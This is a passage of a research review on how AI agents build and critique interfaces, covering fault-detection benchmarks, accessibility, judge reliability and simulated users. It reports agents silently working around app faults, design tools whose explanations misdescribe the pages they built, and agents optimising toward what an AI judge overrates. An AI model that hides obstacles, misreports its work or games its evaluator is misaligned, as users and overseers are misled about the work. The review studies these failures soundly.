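The raters also had real differences of taste. Thirteen of them returned to explain their choices on the closely split pairs. Most of what they looked for was ordinary and shared, such as readable text, a clean layout and an obvious main button. But some wanted a few calm options, while others wanted more information on the screen. Some found pale pages trustworthy, and others thought dark ones looked more premium. They also disagreed about large decorative pictures and about how many secondary controls to show.

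*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports the same agreement figures as *DesignPref* and the same results for each type of screen. It also describes 20 people judging 600 pairs, with 13 returning to write 1,378 explanations. The two papers almost certainly use the same labels, so the later one doesn't confirm the earlier one. *DesignPref* says that all the raters had at least a year of professional experience in interface design, but the 2026 paper says they ranged from students who had taken an introductory course to people with design-related jobs. Part of the disagreement among raters may therefore reflect differences in training.

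The later paper helps show whether the raters had lasting preferences or were choosing erratically. When the 13 saw their old choices again, they kept 92.7% of them, but this is limited evidence because people shown their earlier answer may stick to it to be consistent. A better test split the design prompts into two halves and scored the reasons each person gave. People who stressed readability over polish in one half tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simple against more complete screens. It was lowest for light or dark themes, at 0.53, and that figure rests on about seven people. The tea shop's owner, for example, might have a lasting dislike of crowded pages but want a dark background only for some of them.

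In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to compare graphic designs, such as posters, logos and flyers, from four image-generating models. Five designers judged aesthetic qualities such as mood, colour harmony and typography, and the other five judged how well each image followed its written description. Both groups also gave overall preferences. For each of the nine criteria, five designers ranked the four models' images for 80 prompts.

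Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For two people who have ranked the same four images, tau is the share of the six pairs they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0. The researchers compared the designers' agreement with that in similar-sized samples from existing data on people's preferences in sushi, films and photographic images. On all nine criteria, designers agreed about as much as people do about sushi or films, and much less than people do about the photographic images.

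The designers' rankings were still more consistent than random ones would be. They agreed roughly twice as much on typography and the placement of elements as on colour harmony. Agreement was only modest even on a criterion that sounds factual, such as whether the requested colours appeared. When all four images roughly match the description, designers may have to decide for themselves which small departure from it matters most.

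Contra recruited the designers for *TASTE*, and three of the paper's authors work there, so the study isn't wholly independent of the Contra Labs benchmark. The two sets of results are compatible because individual differences partly cancel out across thousands of votes, which can produce a fairly steady ranking even when a single designer's choice is hard to predict. Contra Labs reports that scores from its design rubric correlate at 0.94 with designers' ratings of the models. That is strong evidence about which models designers generally like, but it doesn't mean the rubric could predict which of two good checkouts the tea shop's owner would prefer.

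### Whose feedback an agent needs

If the *DesignPref* figures apply to the owner, another person's choice between two AI-made screens would match the owner's about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match would be 72% for forms, which make up most of a checkout, but little better than chance for login pages. Asking more people would give a better estimate of what people in general like, but the owner could still be in the minority. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on a pooled set 20 times as large.

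People who say an agent needs human feedback on a design often mean feedback from a particular person or audience. For a shop's web page, the owner can say whether it suits the shop, while customers can better show whether it makes them willing to pay. An outside designer can help with readable text and an obvious main button, since most designers want those, but has less authority on whether the page should be dark or how much it should show at once.

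The choice of judge probably matters more as agents improve. Almost any designer could have told the owner to choose the human design over DeepSeek V4 Pro's. But the designers were nearly evenly divided between the human design and Fable 5.2's, so the owner would learn much less from any one of them. Once all the options are competent, the decision depends more on what the shop wants.

These studies mostly asked people which design they preferred, so they leave out much of what can go wrong when someone uses a design. People with quite different tastes would probably all complain about a Pay button that does nothing for a second after it's clicked, so the owner could rely on almost anyone who tried the page to notice that sort of fault.

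## Defect-finding tests: what agents notice in an interface

Researchers can measure whether an agent would notice a fault like the tea shop's late Pay button. They give it an app with known faults, let it use the app, and calculate its recall, the share of those faults it reports. The method suits bugs and usability problems better than questions of style, because researchers can count something as missed only if it is definitely a fault.

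*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed of these tests. It uses 508 faults in 61 Android apps, taken from public bug reports. Slightly over half are interaction faults, where the app responds wrongly to something the user does. In a to-do app, searching for "Exercise" leaves the whole list on the screen. A stock-market app, when switched to Chinese, changes its language label from EN to ZH but keeps showing the news in English. The rest are display faults, which are visible in a single screenshot. A recipe app shows a menu option as a row of empty squares, and a music app's settings list has two icons much bigger than the others.

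Chen and colleagues wrote 384 tasks that take an agent through the faulty parts of these apps. The tasks don't mention the faults or explain how the app should behave.

### Reaching, triggering and detecting

An agent can miss a fault because it never opened the right screen, never took the action that triggers the fault, or saw the result but didn't recognize it as a fault. Chen and colleagues scored these stages separately, as reaching, triggering and detecting. A display fault needs no action to trigger it, so it counts as triggered once the agent reaches the screen. The table shows recall at each stage on a single attempt.

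| System | Reached | Triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents (average of 3) | 93.72% | 85.72% | 51.36% |
| General models (average of 6) | 85.40% | 75.50% | 36.48% |
| Models trained to operate screens (average of 4) | 48.88% | 40.27% | 4.18% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.52% | 88.47% | 57.02% |

Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had the highest detection recall of the 13 systems. It triggered about 450 of the 508 faults but reported only about 290, leaving about 160 that it triggered and did not report. Its recall and F1 score (a combination of recall and precision) imply that about 89% of the faults it reported were real.

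Agents detected more faults when they ran inside a harness. Opus 5.5 detected 47.44% of the faults without Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra went from 45.27% to 54.53% inside Codex. Chen and colleagues read the agents' records and found that those in a harness more often waited, looked again or retried a step before deciding. Codex's recall also rose to 70.21% over three tries, so some of its misses were due to chance.

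An AI judge scored all these runs, using criteria for each app that the researchers had drawn from developers' bug reports. Checked against human labels, the judge found 97% of the correct detections, so its errors are much too small to explain why agents missed about half the faults. The lack of human testers is a bigger gap. Each fault came from a bug report, so somebody had noticed it, but that person may have been one of thousands of users. A professional tester given the same tasks would miss some faults too.

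### Why agents overlook faults on the screen

Layout faults were harder to detect than garbled text and broken images. Claude Code reached nearly all the screens with either kind of fault, but reported 62.09% of the text and image faults and 53.62% of the layout faults. Eleven of the 13 systems had a higher F1 score on text and image faults than on layout faults.

A row of empty squares is wrong in any app, but to spot a layout fault, an agent has to infer from the rest of the screen what the designer intended. An oversized icon is wrong only if the icons around it are meant to match, and a narrow gap may be deliberate. Even the AI judge, which had criteria for each app, sometimes mistook a compact layout for a misaligned one or missed an element that had shifted slightly but still looked plausible.

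Agents also struggled with actions that appear to work but produce the wrong result. Claude Code reported 45.59% of these defects. In the stock-market app, for example, the label changes to ZH, so an agent that checks only the label will conclude that the switch worked. To catch the defect, the agent has to remember the intended result and compare it with the whole page.

Agents sometimes mistake an app's fault for their own error. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a to-do app whose "Clear Completed" button leaves the completed tasks where they are. Some agents assumed they had clicked in the wrong place. Others found another way to finish the task without mentioning the button. Gao and colleagues think this happens because training rewards agents for completing tasks, and an agent that works around obstacles completes more of them.

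Their own test was smaller, with 26 faults in 12 apps, and its agents were open models that are now old. The best one found 16.73% of the faults on a single attempt, even though it had been told to report them. Most of the agents found none of the faults caused by the order of the steps rather than by one broken part. Chen and colleagues later saw newer agents blame themselves in the same way.

An agent that attributes a problem to its own error is often right, because agents do misclick. But agents can also blame the app for their own errors. Without a harness, Opus 5.5 accidentally opened the wrong post and reported that the app's navigation was broken. In Claude Code, it checked whether it had misclicked by trying again, and found that the navigation worked.

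Retrying is a sensible way to tell the two apart, but it could hide the tea shop's problem. If an agent presses Pay, sees no change and presses again, it may then see the confirmation page because the first press has finally taken effect. The second press seems to have worked, so the agent has no reason to report a delay.

### Whether it is enough to ask

A general request to test an app is not enough for agents to find such faults reliably. In *GUITestScape*, the agents' job was to look for faults, and even the coding agents missed about half.

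More specific questions worked much better. Chen and colleagues added two verifiers, which are prompts that have a model inspect the agent's work in progress. One checks a screenshot for listed problems such as clipped text, overlapping elements, and misaligned items. The other compares the screens before and after an action to judge whether the app responded properly. For this comparison, the model is also instructed not to mistake the agent's own misclick for a fault. The researchers tried the verifiers with three agents and did not retrain any of them.

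| Agent | Triggered, working alone | Detected, working alone | Detected with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.92% | 7.48% | 57.02% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.14% | 36.42% | 61.27% |
| Seed-1.8 | 80.31% | 40.55% | 70.97% |

With the verifiers, agents reported nearly as many faults as they had triggered without them. They also became more accurate. The F1 scores imply that the share of Gemini's reports that were correct rose from about 63% to 85%, so it did not find more faults by reporting everything that looked odd.

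The verifiers worked from a general checklist and saw the task, the screens and the agent's previous actions. They did not have the AI judge's criteria for each app, so most of the missed faults were recognisable without inside knowledge of the app.

It is less clear which part of the change caused the improvement. The verifiers added a checklist, a separate check of each step, and possibly a better model. By default they run on Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than the small UI-TARS model. But Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 5.5, which detected only 47.44% of the faults when it had to operate the app and look for faults at the same time. This suggests that dividing the work and asking narrower questions matter too, not just the strength of the model.

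The graders also differed, since people scored the agents when they had verifiers and the AI judge scored them when they didn't. This may explain why UI-TARS detected slightly more faults with help than it had triggered alone, but it is unlikely to account for gains of 25 to 50 percentage points.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that agents miss many faults unless something makes them check for particular kinds. A person can write a checklist once for agents to use on every run, which is much less work than watching each run. But the checklist only helps with the kinds of fault it lists, and nothing on it would make an agent object to the tea shop's purple gradient, or to a sensible-looking checkout that asks for the card before the delivery option.

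### Requirements that nobody states

Users who ask agents to build software leave out requirements they take for granted or have never thought about. Accessibility, meaning that people with disabilities can use a product, is a good test of how agents handle such requirements, because web guidelines for it are published and programs can check many of them.

In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents build 90 websites, using four models. Each site was a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal. The prompts described the features in detail but did not ask for accessibility. Scripts then used each site while three automatic checkers looked for accessibility violations.

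Eighty of the 90 sites passed every functional test, but none was fully accessible. The average site had about 80 faulty elements. All 90 had text too faint against its background, and many had form fields or buttons without names that a screen reader could read aloud.

The models evidently knew about accessibility. Of the 81 runs with readable summaries of the model's reasoning, 39 had summaries that mentioned it at least once. Agents took an average of 38 checking steps per run, but none of those steps tested accessibility. They could have caught the faint text even with poor vision, because a program can calculate contrast from two colour codes.

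Huq and colleagues repeated 24 of the builds with each of two Skills to test the effect of giving agents accessibility instructions. A Skill is a file of guidance that an agent loads when a task matches the file's description. The general Skill covered many accessibility guidelines, while the other covered contrast and included scripts for measuring it. The accessibility score in the table starts at 100 and falls as more elements are faulty and as the site breaks more kinds of guideline.

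| Measure | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with poor contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Runs that checked accessibility | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Both Skills made the sites more accessible, but not fully accessible. With the general Skill, every run with readable reasoning mentioned accessibility, but fewer than half the runs tested it. The contrast Skill led to far more testing, nearly all of it with the scripts provided. Agents seem more likely to do a check when they are given a command to run.

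The general Skill also seriously harmed functionality. Sites built with it failed more than a fifth of their functional tests, and the meal planner did worst, with its pass rate falling from 93.06% to 62.50%. Agents presumably broke working features while repairing accessibility and did not retest them. The smaller drop with the contrast Skill may be due to chance, since repeated builds with identical settings often differed by more.

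Some repairs caused new accessibility problems. Agents gave buttons longer hidden names that no longer matched the visible words, which can help someone using a screen reader but confuse software that takes spoken commands. Three blind testers tried one site of each type, built with and without the general Skill. With the Skill, the number of problems they reported fell in five of the nine comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in one. One tester reported nine problems in the meal planner built with the Skill and ten in the one built without it.

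The study shows that agents can leave out a requirement they know about and could test. A detailed reminder, here a Skill, gets them to meet part of the requirement but makes the rest of the site somewhat worse. A Skill contains much more than a sentence such as "make it accessible", so the study doesn't show what a brief request would achieve.

The problem extends beyond websites. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple request hides a further need, such as protecting privacy or avoiding serious harm. An agent could discover the need by exploring an environment simulated by a language model. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. These results date from February, and newer models may do better.

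### Broken design promises

Many tools that generate interfaces also explain their designs. An explanation might promise a three-column grid and tabs that work from the keyboard. In August 2026, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen wrote in *UX Roundup* that such tools break a quarter of their design promises, a figure from *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers gave 24 tasks to each of five tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt), producing 120 interfaces. They collected every statement in each tool's explanation that was specific enough to check, ignoring vague ones such as "user-friendly". Two people then compared each statement with the finished interface. A statement earned 1 point if the interface matched it fully, half a point if it matched partly, and nothing if it did not match.

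The average score was 0.75, which could mean that three quarters of the promises were kept in full and the rest not at all, or that half were kept in full and half in part. Averages ranged from 0.53 for Firebase Studio to 0.87 for Claude. Scores averaged 0.66 on tasks about behaviour, such as booking a table or recovering from an error, and 0.81 on tasks about visual style.

When a page doesn't match its description, the mismatch is easier to see in its style than in its behaviour. People can check that a page has a dark background by looking at it, but to check that a form saves their work after an error, they have to cause one. Imteyaz and colleagues point out that these hidden failures are the hardest to notice for people without design training, who are often the ones using the tools.

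The study also tested whether the tools met needs that the prompts only implied. Each task called for two established design principles without naming them, and raters judged whether the interface followed each one. ChatGPT did best, following 35 of 48 principles. On the eight tasks about behaviour, though, it followed 6 of 16, and none of the other four tools followed more than 1. These principles came from a list of usability heuristics that Nielsen published in 1994. One of them is that a system should keep users informed about what it is doing, which the tea shop's Pay button fails to do.

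The tools had to write plain web code without component libraries. Many libraries come with loading indicators and error messages, so this rule may have lowered the scores for implied principles. It is a weaker explanation for broken promises, since the tools chose what to promise. Each tool had only one try at each task, and the study did not test prompts that named the principles.

Imteyaz and colleagues did not ask the tools to compare their explanations with the pages. An agent could do that, using its own promises as a checklist. Until it has, the shop's owner should treat the explanation as a plan rather than a report on the page.

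### What an agent can perceive

The defects an agent notices also depend on how it examines the work. It can find a button with no name or a missing error message by reading the code. A still screenshot can show overlapping text, which may be hard to predict from the code. The agent has to press a button to discover that it does nothing. It needs video, or a series of images taken close enough together to show the movement, to judge motion.

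*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps an agent to see and use what it builds. Its benchmark has 984 tasks, each based on a real desktop application. The model gets screenshots and a written description of the application, and has to build a working copy. A script then clicks through the copy and checks its parts, colours and layout. Another program compares the copy's appearance with the original's and gives a visual score from 0 to 1.

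VF-Coder has one agent to plan the work, one to open the program and try it, and one to repair the code. Its developers ran it with Gemini 3 Flash, then removed parts to see what each contributed.

| Version | Tasks solved | Visual score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 21.68% | 0.4284 |
| VF-Coder working from text only | 24.79% | 0.5193 |
| With an agent that sees and uses the program | 27.64% | 0.5390 |
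| With screenshots of faults for the repairing agent as well | 28.29% | 0.5584 |

The full system solved 6.61 percentage points more tasks than the model alone. About half of that gain, and about 70% of the gain in the visual score, came before the system could see anything. This is probably because a quarter of the model's first programs would not start. An agent can fix that by reading error messages, and a program looks more like the original once it opens.

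Visual feedback helped agents more in finding faults than in repairing them. Adding an agent that tried the program raised the score by 2.85 points, while giving the repairing agent a screenshot of each fault added only 0.65. Once an agent had described a fault in words, a screenshot did little more to help get the program working, though it did help with appearance. The testing agent could also click on things, so the 2.85-point gain came from using the program as well as seeing it.

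These gains were modest and came with an increase in the average cost of a task from about 1.5 cents to 21 cents. Gemini 3 Flash is also well behind today's best models. Because the benchmark scores how faithfully an agent copies an application, an agent could score well by reproducing an ugly one.

Agents find timing harder to perceive than layout. If an agent takes its screenshot after the page has settled, the picture is the same whether the Pay button responded in a tenth of a second or in two seconds. If it looks sooner, it can mistake slow loading for a fault. Gao and colleagues found that agents sometimes did this with pages that took six or seven seconds to load. Waiting longer would avoid those false alarms, but the agent would then miss glitches that last a few milliseconds. Chen and colleagues saw Opus 5.5 make the same kind of mistake, though inside Claude Code it waited, looked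 again and saw the page's content appear.

An agent that can write code can measure a delay with a timing test instead of judging it by eye, and get a more exact figure than a person could. As with contrast, the measurement is easy once something prompts the agent to make it.

Timing measurements can't settle every question about motion. When Nielsen made a music video with AI, he preferred a watercolour style in still images, but the video models rendered it badly, so he switched to a photorealistic one. A similar watercolour style had worked well in an earlier, more fanciful video. This is one person's experience, but it shows why approval of a still image may not carry over to the moving version.

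The evidence is thinnest for games and sound. *GUITestScape* and Gao and colleagues' benchmark have no category for animation, music or how a game responds to its controls. The agents in these tests also couldn't perform every gesture a person can. For example, Gao and colleagues knew of no agent that could zoom in on a share-price chart, which users of trading apps do all the time.

Games would be a demanding test because so much of their quality depends on timing. If a character jumps a tenth of a second after the player presses the button, a functional test would pass, but a player may find the game sluggish without knowing why. An agent that pauses to think between screenshots isn't playing at the speed the game was made for, so it may complete every level and still be a poor judge of how the game feels. It may also be unable to hear the game, just as the model that checked the Anthropic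 engineer's music program couldn't hear the music.

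## Comparisons of AI judges with human judges

People in a feedback loop find faults, but they also decide whether a revised checkout is better than the old one and whether it is good enough to use. If an AI judge made those decisions as people would, an agent could build a page and revise it overnight using the judge's decisions, without the tea shop's owner. But if the judge consistently erred in one direction, the revisions would move the page away from what the owner wants.

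An AI judge that scores one page at a time, say from 1 to 5 for usability, needs a consistent standard for each score. A judge that chooses between two pages made for the same request only has to identify how they differ and which differences matter more. Researchers test both methods by the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the AI judge and people give the same verdict.

### How often judges match experts

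*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison for web pages. Experts with software backgrounds labeled 654 pairs of AI-built pages from a public voting site, marking each pair as a win for one page or a tie. The AI judges read the request and the code, and those that accept images also got a screenshot of each page. The table shows how often some of the AI judges agreed with the experts.

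| Judge | Scoring each page alone | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.86% | 70.34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.17% | 70.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.31% | 65.75% |
| Agent that used the pages | 60.55% | – |
| People | – | 84.56% |

About one pair in six was a tie, so a judge that always named the same side would have matched the experts about 42% of the time. The best models scored well above that but about 14 points below people. Choosing between two pages raised agreement by more than 8 points on average.

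The agent clicked through each page, tested its functions and scored the pages one at a time, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4.1's 60.86%, not its 70.34%. On that comparison, using the page didn't raise the agent's figure, but it didn't lower it by ten points either.

Li and colleagues identified two faults that help explain the gap between AI and human judges. One is that AI judges reject a solution that differs from the request only in its details. In one case, the request called for a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", but the page labelled the row "Presentation". A person accepted this, while a model and an agent both rejected it, although they had been instructed to accept equivalent features.

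The other fault is misjudging whether a function works. On a separate set of 502 checks, GPT-4.1 read the code and recognised 90% of the working functions, but 28% of the functions it passed didn't work. It could find code that looked relevant but couldn't tell what the code would do when run. A smaller share of the agent's passes were wrong (18%), but it recognised only 70% of the working functions, because it sometimes failed to operate the page and then marked the function as broken. Each was right on 75.1% of the checks. Combining an agent with a model raised agreement with the experts by only just over one point.

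Swapping the order of the two pages changed GPT-4.1's verdict on about one pair in six, and these pairs were no more likely than others to be ties. GPT-4.1 also relied mostly on the pages' code, which customers don't read. It did nearly as well with the code alone (69.57%) as with code and a screenshot, but fell to 60.55% with the screenshot alone.

### What a rubric does for human judges

The experts agreed with each other so well partly because they had a rubric for each request. It was a tree of yes-or-no tests covering what the user wanted, how the page looked and how it behaved. Before introducing it, Li and colleagues had two experts judge 100 pairs without one:

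| Agreement between two experts | No rubric | Hand-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Ties counted as a verdict | 65.0% | 92.0% |
| Ties left out | 91.3% | 95.5% |

Nearly all the improvement in agreement concerns ties. Even without a common list of tests, when both experts picked a winner, they picked the same one nine times out of ten. The list gives them a shared idea of how large a difference has to be before one page wins, which they lacked before.

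Higher agreement doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, since two people told to count purple gradients would also agree almost perfectly. To show that a rubric helps judges recognize quality, researchers would need to find that verdicts reached with it better predict something outside the rubric, such as which page the person who requested it prefers. There is some reason to doubt this, because even without a rubric the experts agreed with the original voters on only 77.4% of pairs, excluding ties, far less than they agreed with each other. Some voters may have been careless. Others may have wanted something they never put in the request, which a rubric written from the request would also omit.

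A rubric probably does some of both. It makes people try functions they would otherwise skip, which should reveal real faults, and it makes them give those functions the same weight. The models' results suggest that a common scale is a large part of the benefit. A rubric raised GPT-4.1's agreement from 60.86% to 65% when it scored pages one at a time, where it had no other standard to go by. When models chose between two pages, asking which was better worked about as well as giving them a rubric.

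### What newer judges add

The models in that study date from 2025. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 6,858 pairs of websites from July 2026. Visitors to the voting site Arena had requested the websites, used them for at least a minute and voted. The test left out ties, so guessing would be right half the time.

Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% when it also had a record of an agent using each site. Neither addition significantly improved GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions. A small model that the researchers trained on about 20,000 earlier votes predicted roughly 70%.

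Using the page can now help a judge, though only a little. The benefit seems to come from watching the page move. In a separate experiment on games, adding the agent's written record of its actions and reasoning changed the trained judge's agreement by 0.04 points, while adding video raised it by about 1.6. The agent's visits helped most with judging simulations and games. But the test software froze each game between actions and ran it for up to half a second at a time, so the result doesn't show that a judge could notice a sluggish jump.

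Each label here is one visitor's vote, so this 70% should be compared with how often a second person would guess that vote. The 84.56% for people in *WebDevJudge* is a poor baseline because those experts shared a rubric. The experts' 77.4% match with voters suggests a figure in the seventies, though it could be lower for closely matched pages, since the designers agreed on only 62% of screens. An AI judge's accuracy may therefore be within a few points of a human stranger's. If so, the quickest way to improve it may be to tell the judge more about the person whose vote it is predicting.

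An AI judge is not interchangeable with a crowd of human voters, because combining many votes tends to cancel out people's individual quirks but doesn't remove a bias built into a model. *DSArena* (2026) compared three current AI judges with human votes on 500 pairs of data analyses made by agents, and each judge agreed with people 66–67% of the time. People leaned towards analyses that finished sooner and had richer visuals, while the judges more often favoured those with more tool calls and files, and gave more weight to statistical justification. The resulting rankings of the agents matched only loosely. A researcher might agree with the judges about the statistics, but a team that used them to choose an agent could easily choose the wrong one for its readers.

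### Critiques tested by the repairs they lead to

A verdict on which page is better doesn't show an agent what to change, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *UXBench* whether a model's critique leads to a better page. They built 41 small working websites of ten types, including checkout and booking pages, dashboards and chatbots. Each of eight models explored a site in a browser and wrote a report on its usability. The software kept each model from stopping until it had tried enough of the controls. Claude Code then used the report to repair the site, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored the result from 1 to 5 without being told which model had written the report.

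The sites scored 3.27 on average before the repairs, which raised scores by between 0.14 points (for Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports) and 0.22 (for GPT-5.4's). Six people with design experience also rated the repaired sites blind, and their ratings rose too, often by more than the automated scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's reports, the average gain was 0.32 points in the human ratings and 0.19 in the automated scores.

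The human and automated rankings of the critics matched less closely. GPT-5.4 came first in both, but Kimi K2.5 came second in the automated ranking and sixth in the human one. The correlation between the two rankings of the eight models was 0.635, and unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 9% of the time. Human ratings exceeded the automated ones most on dashboards, data visualisations, chatbots and mobile screens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scorer is less sensitive to visual coherence and polish, which people perceive directly.

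An AI critic can help improve a page and still be poor at naming what is wrong with it. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on well-designed web pages paired with versions in which some detail of the type, spacing, colour, layout or consistency of style had been deliberately spoiled. The models had to pick the spoiled version, name every kind of fault and mark every affected area. The best model got all of this right in 24.7% of cases, by a strict standard that counted one missed area as failure. When the models only had to rate a page's overall look, they agreed moderately well with professional designers.

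Deng and colleagues then had each model repair the spoiled page using its own diagnosis. Correct diagnoses tended to go with successful repairs, but not always. A page may improve after a mistaken critique or stay broken after an accurate one, so the tea shop's owner would learn more from trying the new page than from reading the model's reasons for the changes.

### Simulated users

The owner might care more about how customers would react than about a critic's opinion. Several companies and research groups now use models as simulated users, each with a profile of details such as age, job and habits.

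*PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Woven by Toyota, trains a model on real people's answers about interfaces. For each answer, a stronger model writes an explanation of why it suits that person and why the other options don't, and the trained model learns to produce both the explanation and the answer. The researchers then revise the model's instructions based on its mistakes.

Special training and details about the rater both helped AI models predict how people had rated the look of websites on a scale from 1 to 9. GPT-5.5, without special training, predicted the exact rating 29% of the time. PerceptUI, which was specially trained, did so 35% of the time with a generic profile and 44% of the time with the actual participant's profile. With the participant's profile, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average.

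Predicting behaviour was harder. Bougie and colleagues used 300 pairs of designs that companies had compared in A/B tests, live experiments that show different versions to different users and record what they do. GPT-5 chose the winning design 90% of the time when it was shown second and 34% when it was shown first. It was right in both orders for only 31% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The reported figure for PerceptUI is 44.3%, but it must be at least 48.5%, because PerceptUI was right 62.1% of the time with the winner first and 86.4% with it second. Either figure is too low for a shop to rely on PerceptUI instead of an A/B test.

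PerceptUI also works from screenshots. Its developers acknowledge that it can't fully capture delayed feedback, error recovery or getting lost between steps, so it couldn't detect the shop's late Pay button. They present it as a complement to human participants.

*Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published by the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group in October 2026, makes a simpler comparison. An earlier survey had asked 604 technology and design professionals to name the field that involves gathering insights about people's needs and turning them into product recommendations. The consultancy put the same question to 120 simulated professionals from a commercial platform. Both sets of answers suggested that no other name has displaced "UX" (user experience). But 84% of the simulated respondents used a UX term, compared with about 70% of people, and the simulated answers included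 far fewer distinct terms.

This was one question about a name rather than a test of an interface, and the platform sometimes reworded the question. Still, losing variety would matter a great deal in usability work. A survey that only needs the most popular answer can ignore the rare ones, but a shop testing its checkout wants to hear from the customer who is sending tea as a gift and can't find where to enter a second address. If simulated customers mostly give the typical reaction, 120 of them could all report that the page is clear even if some real customers would get stuck.

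### Leniency towards AI-made work

An AI judge might score everything too generously, prefer AI-made work to human work, or prefer work by its own model. The evidence for each of these biases is different.

On concrete criteria, AI judges are generally only slightly more generous than people. In *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's scores for web applications with people's and found that the judge averaged about 0.04 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap can be much larger when work looks tidy but has a hidden fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI judge that gave some code 4 out of 5 where a person gave it 2. According to the paper, AI judges tend to reward neat structure, familiar names and helpful comments, and give too little weight to what the code does when it runs.

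AI judges have strongly preferred AI-made work to human work, at least in text. In a 2025 study, Laurito and colleagues asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The models chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. The models are old, and nobody has shown that the figures apply to web pages. But if a tea shop let a similar judge choose between the owner's product descriptions and an agent's, it would probably choose the agent's, even if customers preferred the owner's.

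It is less clear whether judges favour their own model in particular. Żatuchin found an extra preference of only 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, although the data could not rule out a preference of about 4 points. Other tests do find such a preference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more a judge favoured a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most pairs of judge and model.

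Self-preference also varies from model to model. On conversations testing psychological safety, *aipsy-judge* (2026) found that Gemini gave its own replies an average score of 4.14, while two other judges gave the same replies 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude scored their own replies slightly lower than the other judges did.

Using a judge from a different company can guard against a judge's bias toward its own model's output, but not against a preference that all the models share. Żatuchin's results suggest that the shared preference is by far the larger problem. A judge tuned to be uniformly stricter would give both descriptions of the tea lower scores and still choose the agent's.

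### Where AI judges suffice, help and mislead

AI judges do best when a question has a definite answer and they have the evidence to settle it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) asked AI judges whether agents had completed assigned tasks on a phone. A simple judge was correct about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a three-stage judge that used the same model and processed twenty times as much text. In *EvoWeb* (2026), an AI judge and human reviewers gave the same verdict on 95% of the tests that the reviewers could settle from screenshots.

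A judge that agrees well with people on single criteria still makes several errors across a whole application. Qiao and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 83.5% of 726 pass-or-fail criteria. Their applications average 26 criteria each, so at that rate about four verdicts per application would be wrong. That is accurate enough for sending an agent back to recheck particular features, but not for certifying that a checkout is ready to take money.

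AI judges can also guide repairs once somebody has identified the fault. Chi and colleagues turned users' complaints about games into lists of broken requirements, such as the player being able to stand on platforms. An agent that checked its repairs by playing the game fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, as judged by a stronger model, compared with 55.4% for an agent that only reread its code. Both agents still had difficulty finding the broken requirements without a list. People therefore had to report the problems once, but could then leave the agent to work on the repairs.

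An AI judge predicting which design people will like is more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing the winner. Suppose an agent makes sixteen checkout pages, and a judge compares them in a knockout contest, picking the owner's favourite in 70% of the pairs that include it. The favourite will win all four rounds 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If the judge stops after two rounds and shows the owner the last four pages, the favourite will be among them 49% of the time, compared with 25% if the four were picked at random. Real odds would be better if most of the pages were poor and worse if all were good.

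An AI judge can narrow down a list of possible faults in the same way. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) gave a model screen recordings of 16 tools that let customers customise a product. The model checked 18 usability criteria one at a time, rated the severity of each problem and suggested improvements. The researchers judged it reliable at identifying usability problems, but still wanted a person to confirm them. Someone at the tea shop would then check a short list of suspected faults instead of searching the whole checkout.

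AI judges become misleading when the answer depends on using the product and they have only partial evidence of what happens. On the 39 tests in *EvoWeb* for which reviewers had to open the application themselves, the judge's agreement with them fell from 95% to 38.5%. These were the hardest cases, so some drop was inevitable, but the judge still gave a verdict on each one. Chi and colleagues' best judge did better when it played the game, but it still failed to recognise 29% of the broken requirements as broken, even though it had the list of requirements.

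As with a reward model, the risk grows when an agent optimises its work for the judge. An agent that revises a page fifty times and keeps whichever version scores higher will add more and more of what the judge overrates, such as tidy code, extra features or phrasing that models rate highly.

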